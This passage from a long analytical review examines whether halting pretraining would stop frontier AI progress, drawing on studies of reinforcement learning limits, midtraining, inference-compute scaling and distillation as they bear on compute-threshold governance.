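| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (August 2026) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026, has the same loss as Fable 5. So the Mythos and Fable class has much better base models than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Post-training has also continued to raise scores. Fable 5.1 scores almost five points above Fable 5 with nearly the same loss, and Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points above an unreleased August model with practically identical loss.

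Lower loss alone doesn't show that the new base models are larger, because better data and algorithms also reduce it. OpenAI's record omits parameter counts and training compute, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against FLOP. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted on Willison's weblog (2026), says that size explains much of the difference in performance between the company's current models and that Astra is the largest. That doesn't establish how Astra's size compares with GPT-4.5's, so Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 remains unconfirmed.

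Anthropic disclosed more about compute. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP each, in many cases far less. By the estimate above, GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in pretraining alone. In the latest Claude family, Fable 5.2 has a larger base model than Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, but Anthropic gives no parameter counts. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, though it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

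There is no comparable evidence for Gemini 4. Google has not matched the two disclosures, and Mowshowitz has called on it to do so. Before Gemini 4 came out, a commenter on the LessWrong post *GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade* guessed that Google's newest chips could allow it to be by far the largest model yet.

### What a pretraining stop would have delayed

A ban on pretraining that began just after GPT-4o's release in May 2024 would probably have prevented GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, if both started from GPT-4o's base model, as their losses suggest. For a year or more, the ban would have blocked a weaker model than the ones it allowed. It might also have allowed GPT-5 and its successors up to GPT-5.2. Their flat loss is consistent with a reused base model, but also with a new one that was cheaper and no better. OpenAI has not said which it used.

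By 2026 the same ban would have held OpenAI back a great deal. OpenAI could not have produced the base models behind GPT-5.3 and later models, including Astra, by post-training GPT-4o. Anthropic would not have had the Mythos and Fable class of models. No one knows how much Anthropic could have improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's base model with two more years of RL, and the best available estimate comes from other developers' models.

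Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. It fits an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's capability index from the model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity. Among models whose base models had equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (with a range of 35 to 75%) came without any improvement in perplexity.

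If that carried over to the leading laboratories, freezing the quality of base models would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it carries over. Developers who could no longer improve their base models would put more people and chips into RL, which might push the figure up. But his calculation allows new base models as long as their perplexity is no better, and some of the 6.9 points may come from pretraining on more useful data, which an outright ban would also prevent.

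A pretraining ban starting now would take time to affect the models the public can use. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models with better bases than anything they sell, and they could keep training them with RL. The ban would first affect the models that come after those. Even then, a ban limited to runs above 10^26 FLOP might not stop Anthropic if its next base model needs as little compute as most of this year's.

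On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would voluntarily delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and concentrate on security and alignment research. The November model in the table, which scores almost seven points above Fable 5.2, is already in use inside the company.

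## Controlled experiments on how far pretraining limits later reinforcement learning

A ban on new pretraining would leave each developer with the base models it already has. If there is a limit to how far RL can improve a fixed base model, the ban would eventually stop that developer's progress; otherwise it would only slow it. Comparing production models can't show whether such a limit exists, because developers change the data, the model size and the RL method all at once. Several teams have therefore trained small models, varying one stage of training while holding the others constant. Their results suggest that there is a limit, that more pretraining raises it, and that RL can improve a model a lot before reaching it.

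### The dispute over what RL adds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current RL methods teach a model nothing its base model could not already do. They compared RL-trained models with the models they started from, giving both many attempts at every problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

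pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with p = 1% nearly always fails on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. If RL raises p to 50%, the score on one attempt rises from 1% to 50%, while the score on 256 attempts rises only from 92% to nearly 100%, because the base model could already find the answer. If RL had taught the model to solve problems the base model couldn't, the trained model would stay ahead at large k too.

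It usually didn't. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. They then tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, an easier set:

| Steps of RL | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
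| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the model was almost three times as likely as the base model to solve a new Omni-MATH problem on its first attempt, but it solved fewer of these problems when each model had 256 attempts. The same crossover appeared in programming and in problems with images. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

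A model with hundreds of attempts may sometimes guess a numerical answer correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. In a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Guessing also doesn't explain the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

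The finding holds up for the models tested, but it doesn't establish that banning pretraining would halt progress. On Omni-MATH, the trained model solved 28% of the problems on the first attempt, while the base model could solve 69% given enough attempts. That gap stayed above 40 points for all six RL algorithms tested. A developer who could never pretrain again could still try to close it, and for most users a model that is right the first time is far more useful than one that is right once in 256 attempts. The RL was also short, at 450 steps compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more of it would get past the base model's limits.

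The ceiling also applies only to a model learning from its own attempts. In their tests, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning beat its base model at every k. Distillation can therefore lift a weak base model above its own limit, but only if someone already has a stronger model to distill from.

### What later studies found

By late 2026, researchers had repeated the comparison many times, with results that varied by task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models from two families on 48,000 mathematics problems. In most of their tests, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, one model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

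Cheng and colleagues attribute both results to changes in how often the model picks each strategy. Pass@k at large k depends mostly on problems a model seldom solves. The model solves more of these problems within k attempts if RL makes a rare but valid strategy more common, and fewer if RL suppresses that strategy. A higher pass@1024 therefore does not prove that the model has learned a new strategy. The team found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach missing from the base model's attempts at the same question. But they compared against only 16 base attempts per question, and a larger sample might have contained some of those approaches.

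*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examtested what further RL does to models that can already reason at length, which is closer to the situation of a developer under a ban. It compared 20 published RL models with their starting points, giving each model eight attempts per problem. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the allowed length or answering correctly more reliably. Problems that the starting model had got wrong all eight times contributed at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting those that only the starting model solved. But 18 of the 20 models had no more than 7 billion parameters, and the tests covered only mathematics and physics.

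RL can improve a model's answers by changing only a few of its tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model answer AIME problems, but substituted the RL-trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed. This replaced about 4% of all tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Just forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. These results fit the idea that the base model already has most of the ability and RL steers it.

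There are clear exceptions. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. After 256 attempts, the RL-trained version had solved 96.3% of the test problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. The RL version solved 33 problems that the starting model never did, and missed only one that the starting model solved. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which the starting model failed every attempt at whole families of problems. Because a model learns nothing from such problems under ordinary RL, the researchers first gave partial credit and later switched to all-or-nothing scoring, and the model went abruptly from failure to mastery.

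Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities by making the base model better at sub-tasks it can already solve. If a problem has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so even pass@1024 will be close to zero. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the long problem 12% of the time. One could say that RL only made existing skills more reliable, but for anyone worried about what the model can do, it has gained a new ability without any further pretraining.

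### When RL goes beyond the base model

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how far pretraining limits later reinforcement learning. They used only arithmetic word problems they had generated themselves, because nobody knows exactly what was in a public model's pretraining data, which makes it hard to tell whether a solution is new. Software generated a graph of quantities that depend on one another, then turned it into a story about, say, animals in a zoo. The number of operations in the graph set the difficulty. An answer counted only if the result and every intermediate step were right.

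They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Then they ran RL on 200,000 problems, choosing a different range of difficulty for each run, and measured pass@128:

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever it had trained on. The base model could already solve nearly all of them given enough attempts.
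- RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42%.
- When the training problems were too easy or too hard, these gains shrank or disappeared.

Zhang and colleagues call the middle range the model's "edge of competence". The result explains much of the conflict between the earlier studies, since standard mathematics tests resemble the first case and unfamiliar puzzles resemble the second. It also makes a fixed ceiling harder to define, because as a model improves, it begins to occasionally solve problems that were out of reach, and a developer can train on those next. The team recommends repeating this process but did not test how much a model could improve this way.

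A second experiment found a firmer limit. The team pretrained models mainly on problems set in one kind of story, plus a small share of very simple problems, with only two operations each, set in another. In the RL stage, half the problems came from the second setting. When that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not transfer the model's skill to it. With 1%, the model learned to solve even the hardest problems in that setting.

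The 1% figure comes from a tiny model and an artificial world, so it is weak evidence of how much exposure a large model needs. The finding that a model needs some exposure is more likely to generalise, because RL can only reinforce what the model sometimes produces. Frontier models' training data includes something on almost every subject, so this limit would mostly affect subjects that are newer than the data or that the developer deliberately left out.

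### Midtraining as a way to raise the limit

A developer may not need a new pretraining run to fill such a gap. The Olmo and DeepSeek teams did midtraining near the end of pretraining, and developers can also do it months after a base model is finished. The model usually still learns by predicting the next token, but from a smaller dataset that often resembles the tasks in later RL. Some researchers call this continued pretraining.

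Zhang and colleagues compared midtraining with RL at equal computation, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. One model received only midtraining, on a billion tokens, and another only RL. Three more split the computation budget, with 20%, 50% or 80% going to RL. On problems as difficult as the training data, midtraining with a little RL gave the best pass@1. On harder problems, with 15 to 20 operations, using most of the budget for RL after a modest amount of midtraining worked better, and beat RL alone by 10.8%.

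The paper also cites work on Llama models, which normally gain much less from RL than Qwen models do. After midtraining on structured reasoning, the Llama models did about as well as the stronger Qwen models. If that is typical, much of the apparent limit set by the base model comes from a shortage of the right data, which a relatively short training run can fix. A ban on new base models would still permit these gains if it allowed midtraining on old ones. If the ban covered midtraining, it would have to distinguish it from ordinary fine-tuning, which can use the same data.

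### How pretraining sets the height and slope of RL gains

None of this shows how the limit moves as pretraining grows. To measure that, a team has to run RL on many base models that differ only in size and amount of data. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, made this practical by using chess. They wrote games as text, with four tokens per move and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. They then pretrained language models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in games between people. The longest runs used about 52 billion tokens.

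The models then went through the usual later stages. In fine-tuning, they learned to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing a move. In RL, they attempted puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move matched the known solution and 0 otherwise. The team did this for 36 combinations of model and pretraining data, with models in four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and tested the trained models on separate puzzles sorted by difficulty.

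For the middle difficulties, a simple formula described the results well:

score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

The score is pass@1, L is the base model's loss at the end of pretraining, and C is the compute spent on RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10^20 FLOP. f(L) is the score a model reaches with C_ref of RL compute, and it rises as loss falls. The slope g is the number of points the model gains each time RL compute grows tenfold.

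Pretraining affected both terms. Models with lower loss scored higher after RL, and this relationship strengthened with more RL, with the rank correlation rising from 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10^20. The slope rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. In the team's fits, ten times as much pretraining data added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each further tenfold increase in RL. Larger models also improved slightly faster.

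Scores can't exceed 100%, so the straight-line trend on a logarithmic scale can't continue indefinitely. To estimate the ceiling, the team fitted the S-shaped curve of Khatri and colleagues to ten runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the only size for which RL had gone on long enough for scores to level off. The ten models differed in how much pretraining they had received, and those with lower loss had higher estimated ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved. This is the most direct evidence that pretraining limits later RL, but it comes from ten very small models. The team estimates that the same measurement on larger models would take about ten times as much RL per run.

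As in the earlier studies, gains on a single attempt did not always carry over to multiple attempts. RL raised pass@16 for the smallest model, but for the larger ones it barely changed or fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often improved pass@16 more. Chess positions have few possible moves, so Shen and colleagues could see why. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it raised the probability of some correct moves to which the model had given less than a 5% chance, but it also made the model more confident in wrong moves. So RL was both drawing out what the model already knew and discovering correct moves it had rarely chosen.

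The team repeated the experiment with text to check that the pattern was not specific to chess. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on mostly mathematical text and saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Each version received the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Again, versions with lower loss scored higher after RL, and versions pretrained on more text improved faster.

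If larger models behave the same way, extra RL will not make up for a weaker base at equal compute. While two models are both still improving, the one with more pretraining starts higher and gains more from each increase in RL. A ban on pretraining would then tend to preserve the lead of whichever developers had the best base models when it began. It would also push every developer to use its chips less efficiently. In the chess fits, the most efficient split gave RL between 20% and 28% of total compute, and the share rose with the budget.

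These models are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than frontier ones, and the formula already gets less accurate near the top of the range. When Shen and colleagues left the 680-million-parameter models out of the fit and then predicted their scores, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for each of the smaller sizes. They warn against treating their numbers as predictions for language models. The small scale does allow a claim about cause that comparisons of commercial models can't support. The 14 mathematical models differed only in how long they had been pretrained, so the longer pretraining must have caused the difference in their results.

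The experiments do not show that frontier models are near the limit of what RL can add. Only the smallest chess models levelled off. OpenAI's o3 scored far above GPT-4o, though their base models had almost the same loss, which suggests GPT-4o was far from that limit in 2024. Nobody has published a run in which RL on a frontier base model stopped helping.

### What a developer could do with a half-finished base model

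In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested what RL can do with the kind of weights a halted pretraining run would leave. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and applied RL to checkpoints from the run.

RL began to help very early in pretraining. Applied after 4 billion tokens, or 8% of the run, it raised the model's pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from about 2% to about 18%. Applied after 10 billion tokens, or 20%, RL alone did as well as the standard sequence of fine-tuning followed by RL, even though it used no worked solutions. Both methods started from the same saved weights, so the result does not show that a model stopped at 20% was as good as a fully pretrained one.

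The early results also depended on the random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, and the reported scores exclude them. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, RL applied directly to the saved versions did worse than fine-tuning. The team tried to remedy this by quadrupling the model's size, which raised its scores but not its gain from RL. Mixing another 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning into pretraining increased the gain substantially. The synthetic experiments also found that the right data mattered a great deal.

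When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to a model checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When they fine-tuned the checkpoint first, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that fine-tuning, not RL itself, causes the narrowing that others have reported in the dispute over pass@k. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in mathematics and still found narrowing. That study, however, used much stronger base models and allowed up to 1,024 attempts instead of 32.

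The result means that whoever writes an order to halt a run can't assume early saved weights are harmless just because pretraining was far from finished. But the percentages should not be applied to frontier runs. DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion tokens, so it passed 4 billion after roughly one part in 8,000 of its run. The abilities that would justify a halt are also much harder than grade-school arithmetic and presumably need far more pretraining before RL can develop them. Stopping early would still leave the developer with weaker performance after RL, which in the mathematical models of Shen and colleagues kept improving as pretraining went from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

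An evaluator could roughly predict how well a saved model would perform after RL without running the RL. Bansal and colleagues found that the more problems a saved version solved before RL, when given several attempts at each, the more it solved afterwards. Before allowing a developer to resume work on a halted model, an inspector could give it many attempts at the dangerous tasks of concern. Even a few successes would be a warning. Complete failure would be less conclusive, because midtraining or partial credit might still allow the model to start learning the tasks.

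## How far extra inference can replace training compute

A developer who can no longer improve a model's weights can still run the model for longer. If enough inference could make up for any shortfall in training, a limit on any kind of training run would be much less effective. Toby Ord, who doubts that RL can keep scaling, thinks developers will rely more on inference. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he gave two reasons why this could undermine compute thresholds, and he revised them that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. One is that extra inference at deployment could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as one trained above it. The other is that a developer could use extra inference during training to produce data for a better model of the same size, then repeat the process with that model.

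### Running a model for longer

Ord's original essay offers a rule of thumb for the first argument:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and someone runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference, an increase of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10^27.

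Using 10,000 times as much inference on every request would be too expensive, but a few important tasks might justify it. If the model has 10^11 parameters and normally writes 10,000 tokens per answer, an answer with 10,000 times as much inference takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Training the bigger model takes 10^27 FLOP, as much as 50 million of these answers. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon (Ord's example) would need far fewer answers.

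Counting inference compute toward a threshold would not easily solve this, because the same weights could then fall above or below the limit depending on how long somebody ran them. As Ord puts it, thresholds are meant to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models post-trained to benefit from long inference, though he admits this would be more complicated.

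The argument depends on gains continuing through four orders of magnitude of inference compute, and Ord accepts that many techniques stop helping well before that. As evidence that developers are overcoming this limit, he cites a chart on which OpenAI's o3 uses 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini without its performance levelling off. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so part of that improvement came from training. During 2025, Ord softened his original claim that inference scaling threatened to "break" governance by compute thresholds. In the revised essay, he argues that it only complicates such governance, because models with more training compute also benefit from inference and will probably remain the most capable.

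### The exchange rate between inference and training

The usual estimate of the trade-off comes from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, who wrote in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They found that one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. Ord's factor of 0.7 is within that range, at about 1.4 orders of inference per order of training. For tasks where a program can easily check each answer, Villalobos and Atkinson thought the trade could extend much further, with six orders of inference replacing three of training.

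Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for the same trade-off in data on recent models. He did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had proposed a treaty based on limits to training compute. The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and the training compute figures came mostly from Epoch AI's estimates. The main analysis used GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions across many subjects) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, he sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this with the models grouped by training compute, and again with them grouped by the half-year in which they were released.

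In every release period, each further increase in tokens raised scores by less, and beyond some point scores levelled off or fell. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks their scores levelled off at a higher number of tokens. But there was no consistent trend in how much a given increase in tokens raised scores. Models with more training compute scored higher with any number of tokens, so the best results required both more training compute and more tokens.

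GPQA Diamond provides the worked example. To score 0.70, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two figures give

log₁₀(1,600,000 ÷ 111,300) = log₁₀(14.4) ≈ 1.16

A difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude would mean 25 times as many tokens, not 14, and the post does not explain the discrepancy. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but the lower one makes inference a better substitute for training. If the lower rate held throughout, the four orders of magnitude of inference compute in Ord's example would be worth about 3.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, compared with 2.9 at the higher rate.

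Counting tokens also overstates the extra compute that inference needs, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. If a developer cuts training compute tenfold by reducing parameters and training data by the same factor, the model has about a third as many parameters. Writing 14.4 times as many tokens then takes only about 4.5 times as much compute.

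This example covers a narrow range of inference. The token counts are totals for a run through the whole benchmark, which has 198 questions. If each question was asked once, the models used about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question, or roughly one page of text and a dozen pages. Both are far below the 100 million tokens per answer in the example above.

A cleaner comparison uses two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one had about nine times as much training compute. Users can set either model to a low, medium or high reasoning effort, and Ruiloba Portilla measured how much each gained from the higher setting:

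slope = (score at high effort − score at low effort) ÷ (log₁₀ tokens at high effort − log₁₀ tokens at low effort)

The larger model scored higher at every token budget. As the budget grew, its score on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, rose 5.15 times as steeply as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model's score rose more steeply, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks.

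Ruiloba Portilla's data point against his conclusion that inference substitutes for training most effectively on hard, long tasks. If the larger model gains more from each tenfold increase in tokens, giving both models more tokens widens the gap between them. Inference would then be a poor substitute on the very tasks that a limit on training is supposed to keep out of reach. However, each model's gain per tenfold increase is estimated from only two data points.

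The broader analysis has larger weaknesses. Once the runs are divided by training compute, tokens and release date, few remain in each group, so the data can't show whether the exchange rate is changing. For most closed models, the training compute is an estimate with wide error bars. Each token band also contains different models, so a plateau may only mean that the models that generate the most tokens are not the best ones. The data also leave out repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and the best one is selected. Ruiloba Portilla names this as a subject for further work.

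### What one model gains from a larger budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has avoided the problem of comparing different models by running the same ones at different budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. When a model's working memory filled up, it replaced its earlier work with a summary and carried on. It could also submit up to 999 answers to a task. In half the runs the software told the model whether each answer was right. These are the average gains from the usual budget, or the upper end of its range, to the largest one tested:

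| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

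HealthBench scores barely changed with over 600 times the usual inference budget. The small gains in software engineering are less informative, because the usual budgets there were already large. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving with more inference. In a set of 71 small hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per task. So the plateaus in Ruiloba Portilla's data do not extend to long tasks with tools, where a model can try something, see that it failed and try again.

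AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the hacking results as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for a weaker recent model. The larger budget therefore widened the gap between them from a little over an hour to about ten hours.

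Better training mattered more than extra inference in AISI's tests of simulated attacks on computer networks. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in a 32-step attack rose nearly sixfold, from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. Some of that improvement came from post-training, which a pretraining ban would have allowed. But a country left with GPT-4o could not have closed the gap by giving it ten times as many tokens.

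Sampling a model repeatedly may solve tasks that a single long attempt misses. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each. With eight attempts, at least one was right for 79.0% of the tasks, but a user without the answers would not know which. Having models criticise the attempts and compare them in pairs raised the share solved to 76.4%. This recovered 9.4 of the possible 12.0 percentage points, or 78% of the possible gain.

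The judge doesn't need to be very good if its mistakes are independent. If it picks the better of two attempts 60% of the time, the majority of 25 votes will be right about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 votes about 98%. In practice a model often repeats the same mistake, and then more votes don't help. With another small model, selection recovered only 24% of the possible gain, or 40% when the judge could see more of the code. A judge also can't select a correct answer that the model never produces. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that even unlimited attempts may not bring the success rate to 100%. Yue and colleagues found the same limit when they compared RL-trained models with their base models.

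### Turning inference into training

Ord's second argument is about making such gains permanent. The process he describes, iterated distillation and amplification, works like this:

1. The developer starts with a model, M0, that can answer quickly.
2. It amplifies M0 by giving it much more inference, such as long reasoning or a search through many possible steps.
3. It trains a new model, M1, to give the amplified answers without the extra inference. This is the distillation step, and M1 can simply be M0 with more training.
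4. It amplifies M1 in the same way. Because M1 is better than M0, its amplified answers should be better than M0's were.
5. It distils those answers into M2, and continues until the new model no longer improves.

The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. The starting network, M0, had random weights. Given a position, it assigned a probability to each move and estimated the chance of winning. Two copies of M0 played 25,000 games against each other, and for every move a search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead. Training then shifted the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and its win estimates towards the actual results.

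After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, 29 million games and, by Ord's calculation, about 1,160 rounds, it stopped improving at a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, which is professional level. Repeated distillation had put a lot of skill into the weights, but more than 2,000 points of the rating still depended on inference during the game.

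Go suits this method unusually well because every game has a winner, so training always has a reliable signal. Among language model tasks, mathematics and programming come closest to that. For other tasks, a developer would need another way to tell that the amplified answers were better, or it would train the next model on mistakes. Ord also notes that the process might level off quickly, need a larger model at each step, take too long per round or require years of engineering. He added in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the method successfully for language models.

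The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes how developers can turn good reasoning found by search into training data. DeepSeek's work on R1 resembled a single round of this process. It used a reasoning model to help write 800,000 examples, then trained V3's base model on them. But R1 still needed long reasoning to answer well, so this training had not removed the need for extra inference.

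A pretraining ban might not affect this loop of amplification and distillation. The amplification steps are inference, and if each new model is the old one with further training, the distillation steps are post-training. The ban would stop the loop only if the developer had to pretrain a new model each time. It would stop a simpler plan that Ord describes, in which a model uses extra inference to write better text for pretraining the next base model.

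Generating the data can take a lot of compute. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind say that synthetic data for Microsoft's Phi-4 accounted for about 25% of its pretraining compute budget, which they consider an extreme case. A developer that wanted to repeat the process many times would therefore need inference to use little compute.

Ruiloba Portilla finds two signs that inference is becoming cheap. The first is that developers train smaller models on more data than they would if they only wanted to minimise training compute. According to the Chinchilla scaling laws, published in 2022, roughly 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. DeepSeek-V4's larger model was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter. Models' parameter counts shrank by about 42% a year relative to the Chinchilla optimum.

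The second sign is the falling cost of running Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used, then tracked the cheapest model at each of several score levels. The median cost fell about 73-fold a year, but this estimate is fragile. Giving more weight to the more precise trends raised it to 32,000-fold, because o1 had been so expensive at one score level. Excluding that level gave 27-fold.

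Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, reaching 27% on FrontierMath took o4-mini about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Even at that rate, after two years a developer could generate 25 times as much reasoning data for the same money.

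None of this shows that anyone is running the loop. A company with hundreds of millions of users wants small, cheap models whether or not it uses them to produce training data. Repeated sampling is another reason to build them. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out the best model to train when a fixed inference budget has to cover all the attempts. With N parameters, D training tokens and k attempts, the limits are

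6ND ≤ training budget and 2Nk ≤ inference budget per token

Halving a model's parameter count allows twice as many attempts and twice as much training data for the same compute. In fits to 106 small models, the best model was much smaller and trained on far more data than one chosen using the Chinchilla scaling laws. The pattern Ruiloba Portilla found would therefore appear even if no developer trained on the results.

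Better evidence for the loop would be a series of models built on one base model whose answers without written reasoning kept improving. Epoch AI notes that the ability to answer this way has been growing exponentially across models, but that RL does not seem to be the cause and larger model size may be. If so, developers had made little progress with the loop by early 2026, or at least had not released the results.

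### Tools and teams of agents

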